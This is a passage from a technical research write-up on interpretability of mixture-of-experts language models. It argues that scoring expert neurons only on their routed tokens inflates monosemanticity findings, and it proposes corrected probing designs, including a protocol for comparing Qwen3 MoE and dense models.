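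Base rates could shift scores in the same direction, since sparser routing raises the highest F1 that a probe can get on a rare concept by always predicting "yes". But real base rates may not shift more in sparser models. *The Illusion of Specialization* reports how much the leading experts for one subject area overlap with those for another, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overall overlap was 0.87 in both OLMoE and Qwen3, which suggests similar shifts. But the lowest overlap was 0.80 in OLMoE and 0.53 in Qwen3, so some shifts may be much larger in Qwen3, the sparser model. These figures are for subjects such as law and physics, and routing could differ more or less for concepts such as subscripts and import statements.

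We would therefore expect the reported trend whether sparse routing makes neurons more monosemantic or only inflates their scores more. Adding more MoE models to the comparison wouldn't separate the two explanations if the sparser ones again had more experts and smaller test sets.

The trend is small enough that a little inflation could produce it. If every expert had a true accuracy of 0.95, for example, the best score would average 0.98 in Mixtral and nearly 1.00 in OLMoE and Qwen3.

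## When a routed-token score is legitimate, and what it can be compared with

For some questions, it is right to score an expert only on its routed tokens, and adding other tokens would make the answer worse. The score becomes misleading when someone uses it to answer a different question or compares it with the score of a dense network that processes every token.

### The case for routed tokens

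A defender of the filter could argue that an expert neuron can affect the model only on tokens the router sends to its expert. On this view, the neuron's role is whatever it does on those tokens, so researchers should test it only on them.

The claim about effects is true of a standard MoE layer, where an expert adds nothing to the output for tokens that aren't routed to it. Training also adjusts an expert's weights only in response to tokens it processed. In the opening example, 1,485 of the LaTeX neuron's false alarms happen only if a researcher runs the expert on tokens it would not normally receive. Those responses don't affect the model's output, and training did not push them to be sensible.

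The claim about roles is more debatable but reasonable for many purposes. Someone who wants to know why a model closed a bracket needs to know what the neuron does while its expert is running. The claim is weaker if the router might change, because further training could send chess moves to the LaTeX expert, and then the neuron's response to them would matter.

Routed tokens are the right population for learning what a neuron does in use, and for that purpose the LaTeX neuron is a good LaTeX detector. But the probing study by Herbst and colleagues doesn't quite measure even this, because they balanced their sample before filtering it. LaTeX makes up 64% of the tokens that the invented expert receives from ordinary text, but 97% of those it would receive from a balanced sample. They would have had to filter ordinary text instead.

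Scoring only expert neurons where they have an effect does little to disadvantage dense networks, because the same rule would hardly help a dense neuron. A dense neuron has no effect when its activation is zero, so the rule would mean scoring it only on tokens where it fires. If it behaved like the LaTeX neuron with forced activations, its F1 would still be about 0.37, because all its false alarms are on those tokens. An expert neuron does gain a real advantage from the filter, but only because the router prevents most of its false alarms.

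### Questions about storage and readability

Whether sparse training reduces superposition is a question about how a network's weights store features. In their toy models, Chaudhari and colleagues could calculate the overlap between features from the weights alone, without choosing any tokens, by adding up how far each feature's direction coincides with those of the others. A routed-token probe is less direct. It tests whether a few neurons can separate a concept from whatever else the router sent to the expert.

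Chaudhari and colleagues also give a reason to expect less superposition in MoE models. Two features that go to different experts don't share any dimensions, so they can't interfere with each other. In one of their toy models, with 20 features and three experts of two dimensions each, features overlapped only with others in the same expert. On this account, some of the benefit comes from dividing features between experts, and some may come from less overlap between the features within each expert. A routed-token score could rise for either reason.

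Whether an MoE layer is easier to read than a dense one depends on both the router and the neurons. A researcher reading the layer sees every neuron on every token, including the zeros. The false alarms the router prevents should therefore count in the MoE model's favour, and the LaTeX tokens the router sends to other experts should count as misses.

| Question | Tokens | Activations | F1 of the LaTeX neuron |
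|---|---|---|---|
| What does this neuron do in use? | Routed | As the expert computes them | 0.93 |
| How well can someone find the concept by reading this neuron? | All | Gated | 0.82 |
| What would this neuron respond to if its expert always ran? | All | Forced | 0.37 |

Of the three, forced activations come closest to answering the question about storage, but they can make an expert look worse than it is. Some of the neuron's false alarms may be arbitrary responses to unfamiliar input rather than features the expert learned to store. A low score with forced activations is therefore weak evidence of superposition, although a high score would be good evidence that the neuron is monosemantic.

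Herbst and colleagues recognise the router's contribution in their definition of "modular monosemanticity", which combines two mechanisms: individual neurons are less polysemantic, and the router sends each expert only a restricted set of related tokens. But their evidence for the first mechanism comes from the probing study, where the router had already restricted the tokens. The router's contribution may therefore count twice, once in the neurons' scores and again as a separate mechanism.

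### Splitting a dense network

A score can improve while the neurons stay the same. Suppose a sample has 1,000 tokens of LaTeX and 1,000 of prose from scientific papers, plus 1,000 tokens of chess moves and 1,000 of prose from chess websites. A neuron in a dense network fires on 90% of the LaTeX, 90% of the chess moves and none of the prose. As a LaTeX detector, it has an F1 of 0.64 and an AUC of 0.80.

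Now suppose a classifier unconnected to the network sorts the documents into science and chess. If we score the neuron only on the science documents, its F1 and AUC both rise to 0.95. If we score it only on the chess documents, it detects chess moves equally well. The neuron now scores as monosemantic for two different concepts, even though no weight has changed. The higher base rate explains part of the rise in F1, but the rise in AUC comes entirely from removing the chess moves.

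A defender could object that an MoE model works differently, because the dense neuron still runs on the chess documents and affects the output there, whereas an unrouted expert does nothing.

We can change the example to meet this objection. Suppose we make two identical copies of the dense layer, call them experts, and add a router that sends science documents to one and chess documents to the other, with a gate weight of 1. The new layer gives the same output as the old one on every token. With gated activations, the neuron in the science expert now fires only on LaTeX, and its F1 over all 4,000 tokens is 0.95. With forced activations, its F1 is still 0.64. The layer is arguably easier to read, since anyone who sees this neuron fire can be sure the token is LaTeX. But each expert still stores its features exactly as the dense layer did.

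Some developers build MoE models in a similar way. In *OLMoE*, Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) describe sparse upcycling, in which developers copy a trained dense layer once for each expert, add a new router and continue training. They note that Mixtral's developers reportedly used this method. The experts start with identical weights. If the router learned to sort tokens faster than the experts changed, routed-token scores could rise before the experts became any more monosemantic.

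The effect depends on how the tokens are sorted. A classifier that split the documents at random would leave about the same mix of LaTeX and chess moves in each group, so the scores would hardly change.

### The layer as one wide network

Yang and colleagues view an MoE layer as one very wide feed-forward layer whose neurons are mostly at zero, and the copied layer is a simple case of this. This view suggests comparing a dense neuron with an expert neuron multiplied by its gate weight, and a dense layer with the whole MoE layer. Herbst and colleagues instead probed experts one at a time and left out the gate weights.

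Even on routed tokens, a probe's score can depend on whether the activations are multiplied by the gate weights. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.0 on one token and 1.0 on another, and its expert's gate weights on those tokens are 0.1 and 0.5. Multiplying gives 0.2 and 0.5, so the neuron contributes more on the second token even though its activation is higher on the first.

Treating the whole layer as the unit also changes what a k-sparse probe can find. Suppose the router divides a concept's tokens evenly among eight experts, sending each token to only one, and each expert has a neuron that detects the concept perfectly. Over all tokens, a probe with one neuron finds an eighth of the concept's tokens and has an F1 of 0.22, while a probe with one neuron from each expert has an F1 of 1. Researchers usually take a rise like this as a sign of polysemantic neurons, but here every neuron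 is monosemantic. An all-token comparison that reported only k = 1 could therefore be unfair to MoE models.

The wide view doesn't imply that expert neurons are monosemantic. Yang and colleagues point out that the neurons within a standard expert are still densely active and can be polysemantic, and that developers train standard routers for performance, not interpretability. The layer is sparse mainly because the router switches off whole experts.

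Whether to match the number of neurons depends on the purpose of the comparison. Extra neurons give researchers more chances to find a good one, but they may also reduce the need for features to share neurons. Yang and colleagues found that widening dense layers raised interpretability scores in small chess models. A comparison meant to isolate the effect of routing should therefore use the same number of neurons in both models. The extra neurons can stay if the aim is to find out whether MoE models are easier to interpret in practice, because they are part of the MoE design.

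### What the existing pairs hold fixed

Active parameters largely determine the computation per token, as Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) note in *Mixtral of Experts*. Matching them therefore makes sense when comparing models that take similar computation to run. Total parameters matter more for superposition, since they limit how much a network can store. Training data and model quality matter because a probe can also fail if the network never learned the concept.

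The table compares the models on most of these points. Each neuron count is the product of the numbers of layers, experts and neurons per expert that Herbst and colleagues list. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, where guessing scores about 25%. It is only a rough guide to quality here, because many of the 58 probing concepts require little knowledge.

| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Neurons | Training tokens | MMLU |
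|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.3 billion | 6.9 billion | 1.05 million | 5.1 trillion | 54.1 |
| OLMo-1B | 1.3 billion | 1.3 billion | 0.13 million | 2 trillion | 32.1 |
| OLMo-7B | 6.9 billion | 6.9 billion | 0.35 million | 2.5 trillion | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 billion | 30 billion | 4.72 million | 36 trillion | 81.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 4 billion | 0.35 million | 36 trillion | 73.0 |
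| Mixtral-8x7B | 13 billion | 47 billion | 3.67 million | Undisclosed | 70.6 |
| Pythia-12B | 12 billion | 12 billion | 0.74 million | 0.3 trillion | Not reported |

The OLMo rows combine two releases. The MMLU scores are for the July 2024 versions, while the token count for OLMo-7B is for the February 2024 original. Herbst and colleagues don't say which release they used.

**Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-4B** are the best pair. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), all the Qwen3 models share a tokenizer and a training set of 36 trillion tokens, and the MoE models have the same basic architecture as the dense ones. So differences in data can't explain much of the gap in probing scores. But the MoE model has far more total parameters and neurons, and is clearly the better model.

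The family also includes a closer match for quality, Qwen3-14B, which Herbst and colleagues didn't include. It scores 81.1 on MMLU, almost the same as Qwen3-30B-A3B, although it uses nearly five times as many parameters per token. If the MoE model's neurons still scored higher than those of Qwen3-14B under the same choice of tokens, model quality would be an unlikely explanation.

The two models may also differ in post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and reason. Herbst and colleagues list the dense model as "Qwen3-4B-Base" but the MoE model as "Qwen3-30B-A3B", and the *Qwen3 Technical Report* adds "Base" to the names of models without post-training. If the list is exact, only the MoE model had been post-trained. However, the list might just be inconsistent, and it is unclear how much post-training would affect neurons for things like subscripts and nouns.

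**OLMoE-1B-7B and OLMo-1B.** Comparing these models can't show whether OLMoE's higher probing scores come from its routing, its longer training or its better recipe. Both have 16 layers and use 8,192 neurons per layer on each token, since OLMoE runs eight experts of 1,024 neurons each. But Muennighoff and colleagues trained OLMoE on about two and a half times as many tokens, with a different data mix. They also changed the normalisation, the initial weights and an optimiser setting, partly to make training more stable. OLMoE scores 22 points higher on MMLU, where OLMo-1B is not far above guessing.

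The data mix could affect the probing concepts directly. Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024), in *OLMo*, trained the original models on Dolma, where GitHub code makes up about 13% of the tokens, while code makes up only about 2.5% of OLMoE's data. If the original OLMo-1B saw a representative sample, it processed roughly twice as much code as OLMoE, despite its shorter training. OLMoE may have seen more LaTeX, since its data includes 21 billion tokens of scientific preprints and the original Dolma lists no equivalent source. A later version of Dolma added preprints, so this difference depends on which OLMo release the researchers probed. But the MoE models led on both code and LaTeX, so the data mix alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

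Herbst and colleagues compared OLMoE-1B-7B with OLMo-7B to control for total parameters. If they used the July release, the comparison also roughly controls for quality, since the two models' MMLU scores are within a point of each other. This pair also has the smallest difference in neuron count, about three to one. For these reasons, it is more informative than the comparison with OLMo-1B, even though the dense model uses about five times as many parameters per token. With either release, the training data and the number of training tokens still differ.

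**Mixtral-8x7B and Pythia-12B.** These models have similar numbers of active parameters but little else in common. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained the Pythia models on about 300 billion tokens of the Pile, which is mostly English, and put consistency across model sizes ahead of performance. Mixtral's developers used multilingual data that they haven't released. Pythia's feed-forward layers run in parallel with the attention layers, which bring in information from other tokens, while Mixtral's run after them. A Pythia neuron therefore can't use the context that attention gathers in the same layer.

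Not all of these differences favour Mixtral. Herbst and colleagues took 42 of the 58 concepts from the Pile, so Pythia had probably seen much of the test text in training. Even so, we can learn almost nothing about the effect of routing from this pair. Mistral 7B would have been a better comparison, because Jiang and colleagues describe Mixtral as having the same architecture as Mistral 7B, except with eight feed-forward blocks per layer instead of one. That pair would still be imperfect, since Mistral 7B has about half as many active parameters as Mixtral, scores 62.5 on MMLU, and was trained on less multilingual data.

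The filter may also be less selective in Mixtral than in the other MoE models, at least by subject. Jiang and colleagues found that its experts received very similar shares of tokens from scientific papers, biology abstracts and philosophy. But indentation in code always went to the same experts, so the filter could still matter for concepts that depend on syntax or layout.

Muennighoff and colleagues also trained a pair of models that is much better suited to this question. The dense model and the MoE model had the same number of active parameters, trained on the same 130 billion tokens, and differed only where the MoE architecture required it. The MoE model reached the dense model's final performance after about a third of the tokens, so even a controlled experiment can't match the two models on both amount of training and performance.

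The toy models have a similar problem in the other direction. When Chaudhari and colleagues matched total parameters, the dense model had more superposition but reconstructed its inputs more accurately, although the difference shrank as they added experts. Some of the MoE models' lower superposition may therefore have come with less accurate reconstruction.

### Which comparisons are fair without correction

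Researchers can safely use routed-token scores to rank the neurons within one expert by how well they predict a concept while the expert is running. All the neurons are scored on the same tokens, so the concept's base rate is the same for each, and a general rise or fall in the scores doesn't favour any of them.

The ranking can still be wrong about what a neuron represents. In the strict router example, the expert ran on any token with feature A or feature B, and the inactivity of a B neuron predicted A with an F1 of 0.947. Suppose the expert also had an A neuron that fired on 80% of A tokens and no others. Its F1 would be only 0.89, so the B neuron would rank above it as a detector of A.

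Researchers can also reasonably compare the same expert at two points in training, as long as the router sends it much the same tokens at both. Muennighoff and colleagues found that OLMoE's routing settled early in pretraining, so this condition may hold for most later checkpoints. Researchers can also compare shared experts with dense layers without filtering tokens, although this wouldn't reveal anything about the effect of routing.

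Comparing two routed experts is riskier, even within one layer, because a concept may be common among one expert's tokens and rare among the other's. Comparisons between MoE models with different routing sparsity have the same problem, and the sample sizes and number of experts also differ.

Comparing routed-token scores for experts with all-token scores for dense networks is consistent in that each neuron is tested on all the tokens it processes. The comparison therefore describes how neurons perform in their own networks, but the two kinds of neuron process different tokens. Similarly, a heart specialist who sees only referred patients might make fewer false diagnoses of heart disease than a general practitioner, without being any better at telling heart disease from indigestion. Herbst and colleagues conclude that expert neurons are themselves less polysemantic, which is like concluding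 that the specialist is more skilled. To support this, they would have to test both kinds of neuron on comparable tokens.

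## Corrected designs

A fair comparison of expert and dense neurons should change only one thing at a time, but the published comparison changes both the network and the choice of tokens. Tian, Xu and Li (2026) show how misleading this can be in *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*. They were studying a different question, whether each expert the router selects for a token covers part of the token's hidden state that the higher-ranked experts miss. They swapped a lower-ranked expert for a control, and the control came out ahead in all 39 cases when they also changed the higher-ranked experts, but the router's choice came out ahead in all 39 when they kept those experts fixed.

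Researchers have used parts of several designs below on MoE models, but no published study appears to have used any of them to correct a probing comparison between MoE and dense networks.

### The whole layer on all tokens

The correction that takes the least compute needs only an ordinary run of the model. The researcher keeps every token, sets an expert's neurons to zero on tokens the router didn't send to it, and probes all the experts in a layer together. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, each probe then picks its k neurons from the layer's 98,304. The MoE model has 48 layers to choose from and Qwen3-4B has 36, so the difference in the number of candidates almost disappears. Both networks also have the same base rates and test-set sizes, and LaTeX tokens sent to other experts count as misses.

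Zhou and colleagues used these gated activations to study six MoE models. They scored each neuron by the total size of its contribution to the layer's output, counting the contribution as zero on tokens not routed to its expert, and ranked the neurons of all experts together within each layer. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the top 6.25% of neurons for two samples from the same domain overlapped by 66%, compared with 16% for samples from different domains. This overlap doesn't show that the neurons are monosemantic, since a neuron can matter mainly for code and still respond to many unrelated things in code. The study also had no dense model for comparison.

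Neurons in frequently used experts build up larger totals because they run more often. When Zhou and colleagues corrected for the number of tokens each expert processed, overlap within domains fell to 49% and overlap between domains rose to 21%. The standard ranking in k-sparse probing has a similar weakness, because the zeros on unrouted tokens lower the average activation of neurons in rarely used experts. Ranking neurons by how well each one predicts the concept on the training tokens would avoid this.

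All-token scoring with gated activations can't separate the neuron's contribution from the router's. Suppose a neuron in the invented LaTeX expert fired on all 625 tokens routed to that expert. It would add no information beyond the router's decision, but its F1 over all 10,000 tokens would be 0.71, not far below the original neuron's 0.82. A high gated score therefore shows that the concept can be read from the layer, but the router may account for most of that score.

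### The same tokens for the dense model

A researcher can also leave the MoE scores unchanged and filter the dense model's tokens in the same way. The two Qwen3 models share a tokenizer, so for each expert, the researcher can probe the dense layer at the same relative depth on only the tokens routed to that expert. The dense model's reported score would then be the best of 6,144 token groups, like the MoE model's. Both networks would have the same base rates, missing negatives, sample sizes and number of attempts.

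The match isn't perfect, because the MoE router sorts tokens using the same vector x that its expert neurons take as input. The dense model represents those tokens with different vectors, so the filter may distort its scores less. A researcher can therefore also build groups from the dense model's own activations. For Qwen3-4B, the researcher would cluster each layer's input vectors into 128 equal-sized groups and assign every token to eight nearby groups. Clusters are a reasonable substitute for a router because Wang and colleagues found a link between similar hidden states and similar routing.

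However, clusters might separate tokens more sharply than a real router does. Tian, Xu and Li compared how much the main directions of variation differ between different experts' tokens with the variation within each expert's own tokens. The ratio was between 0.78 and 1.06 across 18 layers in six MoE models, so real experts receive heavily overlapping kinds of input. Tight clusters could therefore raise the dense model's scores more than a real router would, hiding a real advantage of MoE models. It would be best to report results for both kinds of group.

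Matching tokens takes little more work than the original study, since the dense model needs about as many probes as the MoE model did. This design is still only a proposal. It would show whether the filter alone can produce scores as high as the MoE model's, but not how expert neurons respond to unrouted tokens.

### Running experts on tokens they did not receive

A researcher can answer that question directly by using forced activations. For each token, the researcher computes and records h for every expert in the layer from the same x, then discards the extra outputs so that later layers receive their normal input. Because the router no longer affects which tokens are scored, this removes collider bias and the filter's other effects.

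Running every expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B takes about as much computation per token as running a dense model with 30 billion parameters, rather than one with 3 billion. Storage is a bigger problem, because at 16-bit precision the model's 4.7 million neurons produce about 9 megabytes of activations per token, or 47 gigabytes for 5,000 tokens. Processing one layer at a time reduces this to about 1 gigabyte.

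The main objection is that experts never trained on these tokens. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* shows mathematically that a token provides no training signal for experts the router doesn't select. Training adjusted the dense neurons on every kind of token, so a comparison using forced activations favours the dense network. If the MoE model still scored higher, that would be strong evidence that its neurons are cleaner.

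Two studies have run experts the router did not choose. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* tested four MoE models on text the models had generated, mostly correct solutions to math problems. For each token, the researchers took the 32 experts with the highest router scores, added random noise to the scores, and drew 32 alternative sets of the usual size. They then ran the rest of the model with each set.

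In the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the choice of experts made almost no difference for 79% of tokens, where the alternative sets on average gave the correct next token a probability above 90%. On the hardest 7% of tokens, the router's set gave the correct token a probability of 40%, and the best of the 32 alternatives gave it 61%. The router's set was the best of all 33 for only 0.8% of these tokens, compared with 3% for a set picked at random.

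The 61% figure relies on hindsight, because the researchers picked the best of 32 alternatives after seeing the correct token. By a less extreme measure, the router's set ranked among the top ten for 37% of the hardest tokens, slightly more than the 30% expected by chance. But retraining only the last layer's router to prefer the better sets slightly improved results on separate competition problems. Some experts therefore seem to be useful on tokens they would not normally receive.

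Tian, Xu and Li replaced some of the selected experts in OLMoE, Mixtral and DeepSeek-MoE. In seven of the nine layers they tested, replacing the top-ranked expert harmed prediction more than replacing all the others together. The experts are clearly not interchangeable, even though their inputs overlap. (The rest of their analysis compares the inputs without running unselected experts.)

These results only partly answer the objection. They concern the output of whole experts, and the alternative experts in the Qwen3-30B-A3B test all came from the top quarter of the router's ranking, so the test was much milder than giving chess moves to a LaTeX expert.

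A compromise would be to score forced activations separately according to how close the expert came to being selected, which the routing margin of Lasy and colleagues measures. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which selects the top eight experts, the bands might be ranks 9–16, 17–32 and 33–128. Tokens for which the expert ranked ninth are probably similar to those it trained on. If a neuron produces many false alarms on such near-miss tokens, lack of training is a weak explanation. If the false alarms appear only at ranks 33–128, they could be arbitrary responses to unfamiliar input.

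### Why reweighting fails

Epidemiologists often correct selection bias with inverse-probability weighting, which gives more weight to people who were less likely to be selected. In Downey's hospital example, a person with neither disease has a 1% chance of being in the sample and so counts as 100 people, while a person with one disease has a 5% chance and counts as 20. The 29 patients with both diseases each had a 9.75% chance, so together they count as about 300 people. The weighted sample reproduces the original population, and the false association disappears.

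Inverse probability weighting requires every token to have some chance of selection. But a standard router is deterministic, so for a given input, an expert's chance of running is either 1 or 0. Every routed token therefore gets a weight of 1, which leaves the routed-token score unchanged. The unrouted tokens have a selection probability of 0, so no weighting of the routed tokens can represent them.

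Estimating the probability from less information to avoid this, such as only whether the token is LaTeX, can correct the base rate but leave F1 too high. In the opening example, the LaTeX expert receives 80% of LaTeX tokens and 2.4% of others, so the weights are 1.25 and 42. Weighting lowers the neuron's F1 from 0.93 to 0.57, but F1 is 0.37 with forced activations on all tokens. The gap remains because each of the 225 routed non-LaTeX tokens counts as 42 non-LaTeX tokens, and the routed ones are nothing like the chess moves that the router sent elsewhere.

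Adding noise to the router, as in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, would give more experts a chance of being selected. If the noise covered all 128 experts, the weights would be valid in principle, but some would be enormous. The researcher would also still have to run experts on tokens they don't normally receive.

Running every expert on every token is simpler. Researchers already have the tokens that weren't routed to each expert, along with their labels, so they can compute the missing activations.

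### Placebo routers

A placebo router divides tokens into groups in a way that should not make neurons more monosemantic. In the easiest version, the researcher draws an equally large random sample of the dense model's tokens for each expert in the MoE model, probes the dense layer on each sample, and reports the best result. Herbst and colleagues used a similar baseline for their specialisation scores, but not for their probes.

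Random groups keep the base rate and the mix of negatives the same on average, so any rise in the dense model's score comes from small samples and repeated attempts. Any further rise when clusters replace the random groups would show how much the kinds of tokens in each group matter.

Another placebo that takes little compute keeps the tokens the same and mixes the neurons together. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compares the output coordinates of its models with random rotations of the same coordinates, and a researcher could do the same with an expert's h. Rotation destroys any alignment between concepts and single neurons but preserves the information that a linear probe using every neuron could find. If the expert has a dedicated neuron for a concept, a one-neuron probe should do much worse after rotation. But if the probe scores well only because it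 always predicts "yes", rotation won't change its score.

Some placebos take more compute because they involve training new models. In *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models* (Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2021), a fixed hash of the current token determined which weights processed it. These models matched or outperformed models with learned routers. *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also cites evidence that fixed, randomly initialised routers can match learned ones. Experts trained with a fixed router can adapt to it, so these results are consistent with the huge loss of performance when researchers randomise the experts in a finished model.

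A hash-routed model assigns tokens to experts by a rule that depends only on the text. A researcher can use the same rule to group tokens for a dense model, so neither network's activations influence the groups. If the hash-routed model's neurons scored higher than the dense model's on these matched tokens, learned sorting could not explain the difference.

A hash of the current token still depends on content. Every occurrence of "7" goes to the same expert, so chance determines whether an expert receives many tokens with digits. A hash of the token's position in the document would avoid this, but the experts could hardly specialise and the model would probably be worse. DeepSeek-V4 already has hash routing in its first few MoE layers and learned routing in the rest, so researchers could compare the two without training anything. However, early layers may represent concepts differently from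 later ones regardless of routing.

Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, offer a way to train with a more meaningful known routing rule. They trained small MoE models on Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts, and reserved four of the 32 experts for each language. The model performed best when about half of the tokens had to follow this rule and the rest could go to any expert, and worst when all of them had to follow it. Falke and colleagues were studying load balancing, not monosemanticity, but researchers could use the same method to separate scientific text from chess, then sort a dense model's tokens by the same rule.

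Training placebo models is feasible at small scale. Mankash and colleagues trained two dense models, two standard MoE models and two models of their own design on 10 billion tokens each, with about the same computation per token. The dense models had 104 million parameters and the standard MoE models 364 million. Results at that size might not hold for models hundreds of times larger.

### What the router already knows

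When a researcher reads a concept from a gated neuron, part of the information comes from the router. Mutual information, written I, can separate the two contributions. It measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If Y is the concept label, R the router's decision and h the neuron's activation, then

I(Y; R, h) = I(Y; R) + I(Y; h | R).

The first term on the right is what the router's decision tells us about the concept, and the second is what the neuron adds once we know that decision.

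In the LaTeX example, 5% of all tokens are LaTeX, so the initial uncertainty about whether a token is LaTeX is 0.286 bits. Knowing whether the router chose the expert removes 0.148 bits, because LaTeX makes up 64% of routed tokens and only 1% of unrouted ones. Knowing whether the gated neuron fired removes another 0.034 bits. By this measure, the router provides about four fifths of the information and the neuron one fifth.

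How the information divides between the router and the neuron depends on which we count first. A gated neuron can only fire when its expert runs, so its activation partly reflects the router's decision. If we count the neuron first, it provides 0.172 bits and the router adds only 0.010. Counting the router first is the stricter test of the neuron, so it suits the question of whether the neuron itself is clean. Someone who only wants to detect LaTeX from the layer could reasonably count the neuron first.

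The decomposition also doesn't remove collider bias, because conditioning on R causes it. In the strict router example, the expert runs on tokens with feature A or feature B, and a neuron fires only on B. Over all tokens, the neuron's forced activation carries no information about A. Once R is known, the activation adds 0.14 bits about A, since a routed token without B must have A. A researcher should therefore also calculate the information in the forced activation alone. For the LaTeX neuron this is 0.091 bits, less than the router's decision provides.

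*Conditional probing* (2021) gives a practical way to estimate what a neuron adds to a baseline, here the routing decision R. The researcher trains one probe on R, with zeros in place of the neuron's activation h, and a second probe on both R and h. The difference in their average log loss estimates I(Y; h | R), at least for information that this kind of probe can use. Scoring the neuron and the router separately and subtracting would be misleading, because both may contain the same information.

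Existing studies suggest that the router baseline could be high. *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models* (2024) predicted a token's part of speech from only the experts it passed through across a model's layers, with accuracy between 0.79 and 0.88 in every model tested except OLMoE. Parts of speech make up 16 of the 58 concepts in the study by Herbst and colleagues, so routing alone might explain much of the scores for those 16. The baseline for one expert would be lower, because whether a token is routed to that expert gives much less information than the token's path through the whole model.

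Routers also carry information about less superficial concepts. In *Routes of Reasoning*, Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026) predicted which of six roles, such as planning or checking, each token played in the reasoning of Qwen3-30B-A3B. A probe on the 128 router scores from one layer reached an average F1 of 0.61. A probe on the full hidden state of 2,048 numbers reached 0.66, and always guessing the most common role scored 0.10. The router scores include those of experts the router did not select, so they again carry more information than R does for one expert.

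A routing decision may reflect little more than the token's identity. In the part-of-speech study, guessing each word's most common part of speech was 91% accurate, better than predictions from any of the routing paths. Researchers should therefore also check what information the neuron adds beyond the token and the routing decision. For a concept such as "contains a digit", the neuron can't add any, because the token alone determines whether the concept applies.

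Zhou and colleagues ran a related check using only token types that appeared in all their text samples. This left 6 to 11 types, which covered 9–16% of positions, but the difference between same-domain and cross-domain overlap was still 74–91% of its original size. The neurons they selected therefore depended on context as well as on the token.

### Equal samples and separate data

Researchers can equalise the base rate without discarding tokens. Recall and the false-alarm rate don't depend on how common the concept is, so researchers can measure both in each sample and then calculate F1 for any base rate they choose. Here are the results for the LaTeX neuron.

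| Tokens and activations | Original F1 | F1 if half the tokens were LaTeX | F1 if 5% were LaTeX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| All, gated | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| All, forced | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.37 |

At a base rate of 50%, all three scores look good, even though more than three quarters of the neuron's forced firings in the original text were on unrelated tokens. Balanced samples allow a fair comparison of the two networks but can hide polysemanticity in both. Polysemanticity is easier to detect at a base rate close to that of ordinary text. At that base rate, the gated score is well above the routed-token score, because the router prevents nearly all false alarms elsewhere. Adjusting the base rate cannot restore the chess moves to the routed sample, so it only complements the other designs.

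At low base rates, a few false alarms have a large effect, so the test needs many negatives. Researchers would need about 32,000 negatives before filtering to have 2,000 for an average Qwen3 expert. That is easy for concepts they can label with a regular expression, but expensive for concepts that need human judgement. They should exclude experts with too few tokens and report how many they excluded, since those experts may be the most specialised.

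Choosing the best expert and scoring it require separate data. Researchers can fit the probes on one set of documents, choose the best expert on another, and score only that expert on a third. The sets should be split by document because neighbouring tokens are similar, and a formula split across two sets would make the test too easy. Similarly, Wang, Fayyaz and Peng split their data by problem and chose the layer on a development set. Zhou and colleagues selected neurons on one set of documents and checked them on another.

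This removes the winner's curse but requires more labelled text, and a network with more experts to choose from still has an advantage. A fair comparison should either give both networks the same number of candidates or also report the score of a typical candidate.

### A protocol for one pair

The following proposal combines the designs above for Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-4B, the best matched of the existing pairs.

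1. Use the versions of both models without post-training. Choose the concepts, the main score and the smallest difference that would matter before looking at any results.
2. Collect ordinary text from varied sources, including some unrelated to the concepts. Split it by document into sets for fitting, choosing and scoring.
3. Run both models on all of it. For the MoE model, save the routing decisions and compute the gated and forced activations of every expert.
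4. Use 36 of the MoE model's 48 layers, which gives 4,608 experts with 768 neurons each. In each of the 36 dense layers, draw 128 random sets of 768 neurons to serve as artificial experts.
5. Give each artificial expert the tokens of a real expert at the same relative depth. Repeat this with clusters of the dense model's own activations, and then with random groups.
6. Fit one-neuron probes for the real and artificial experts, both on their own groups and on all tokens. Use forced activations for real experts on all tokens, and equally large samples throughout.
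7. In each condition, choose the best candidate on the second set of documents and score it on the third. Report the median candidate too. Convert every F1 to the concept's frequency in ordinary text.
8. Calculate how much each winning expert neuron adds to the routing decision, and score the neurons again after a random rotation. Report gated scores for the whole layer separately, as a measure of how easy it is to read.
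9. Resample whole documents to estimate the uncertainty of each difference.

Step 4 gives both models the same number of candidates, but the dense model's sets must reuse neurons because each layer has only about 9,700. The median score therefore matters as well as the best one.

The table shows four possible results, with invented F1 scores. In all four, the MoE would have the same lead of 0.15 if its scores on routed tokens were compared with the dense model's scores on all tokens, as in the published type of comparison.

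| Result | MoE, routed tokens | MoE, all tokens | Dense, matched groups | Dense, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation only | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Real difference only | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Some of each | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Unclear | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If the MoE model's lead disappears when both models are scored on all tokens, and the dense model catches up when scored on matched groups, the choice of tokens explains the lead. If the MoE model keeps its lead on all tokens, its neurons are more monosemantic. This holds even if matched groups also raise the dense model's score, though the published comparison would then have been right by luck.

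The result is unclear if expert neurons look monosemantic only on routed tokens, but the same filter doesn't raise the dense model's score. Grouping tokens by the rank the router gives the expert, and scoring each group separately, could help show whether the expert's score drops when all tokens are included because the added input is unfamiliar or because its neurons are polysemantic.

A real difference could still come from the MoE model's higher quality rather than its routing. Researchers could test this by repeating the protocol with Qwen3-14B.

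## Evidence that does not depend on selecting routed tokens

A few studies have examined MoE models without scoring experts only on the tokens routed to them. They measured the weights of toy models, neurons in models trained on chess games, and the outputs of whole layers, among other things. MoE models looked cleaner than dense ones in the toy models and the main chess comparison, but not in the layer outputs. None of these studies repeats the probing study by Herbst and colleagues on all tokens.

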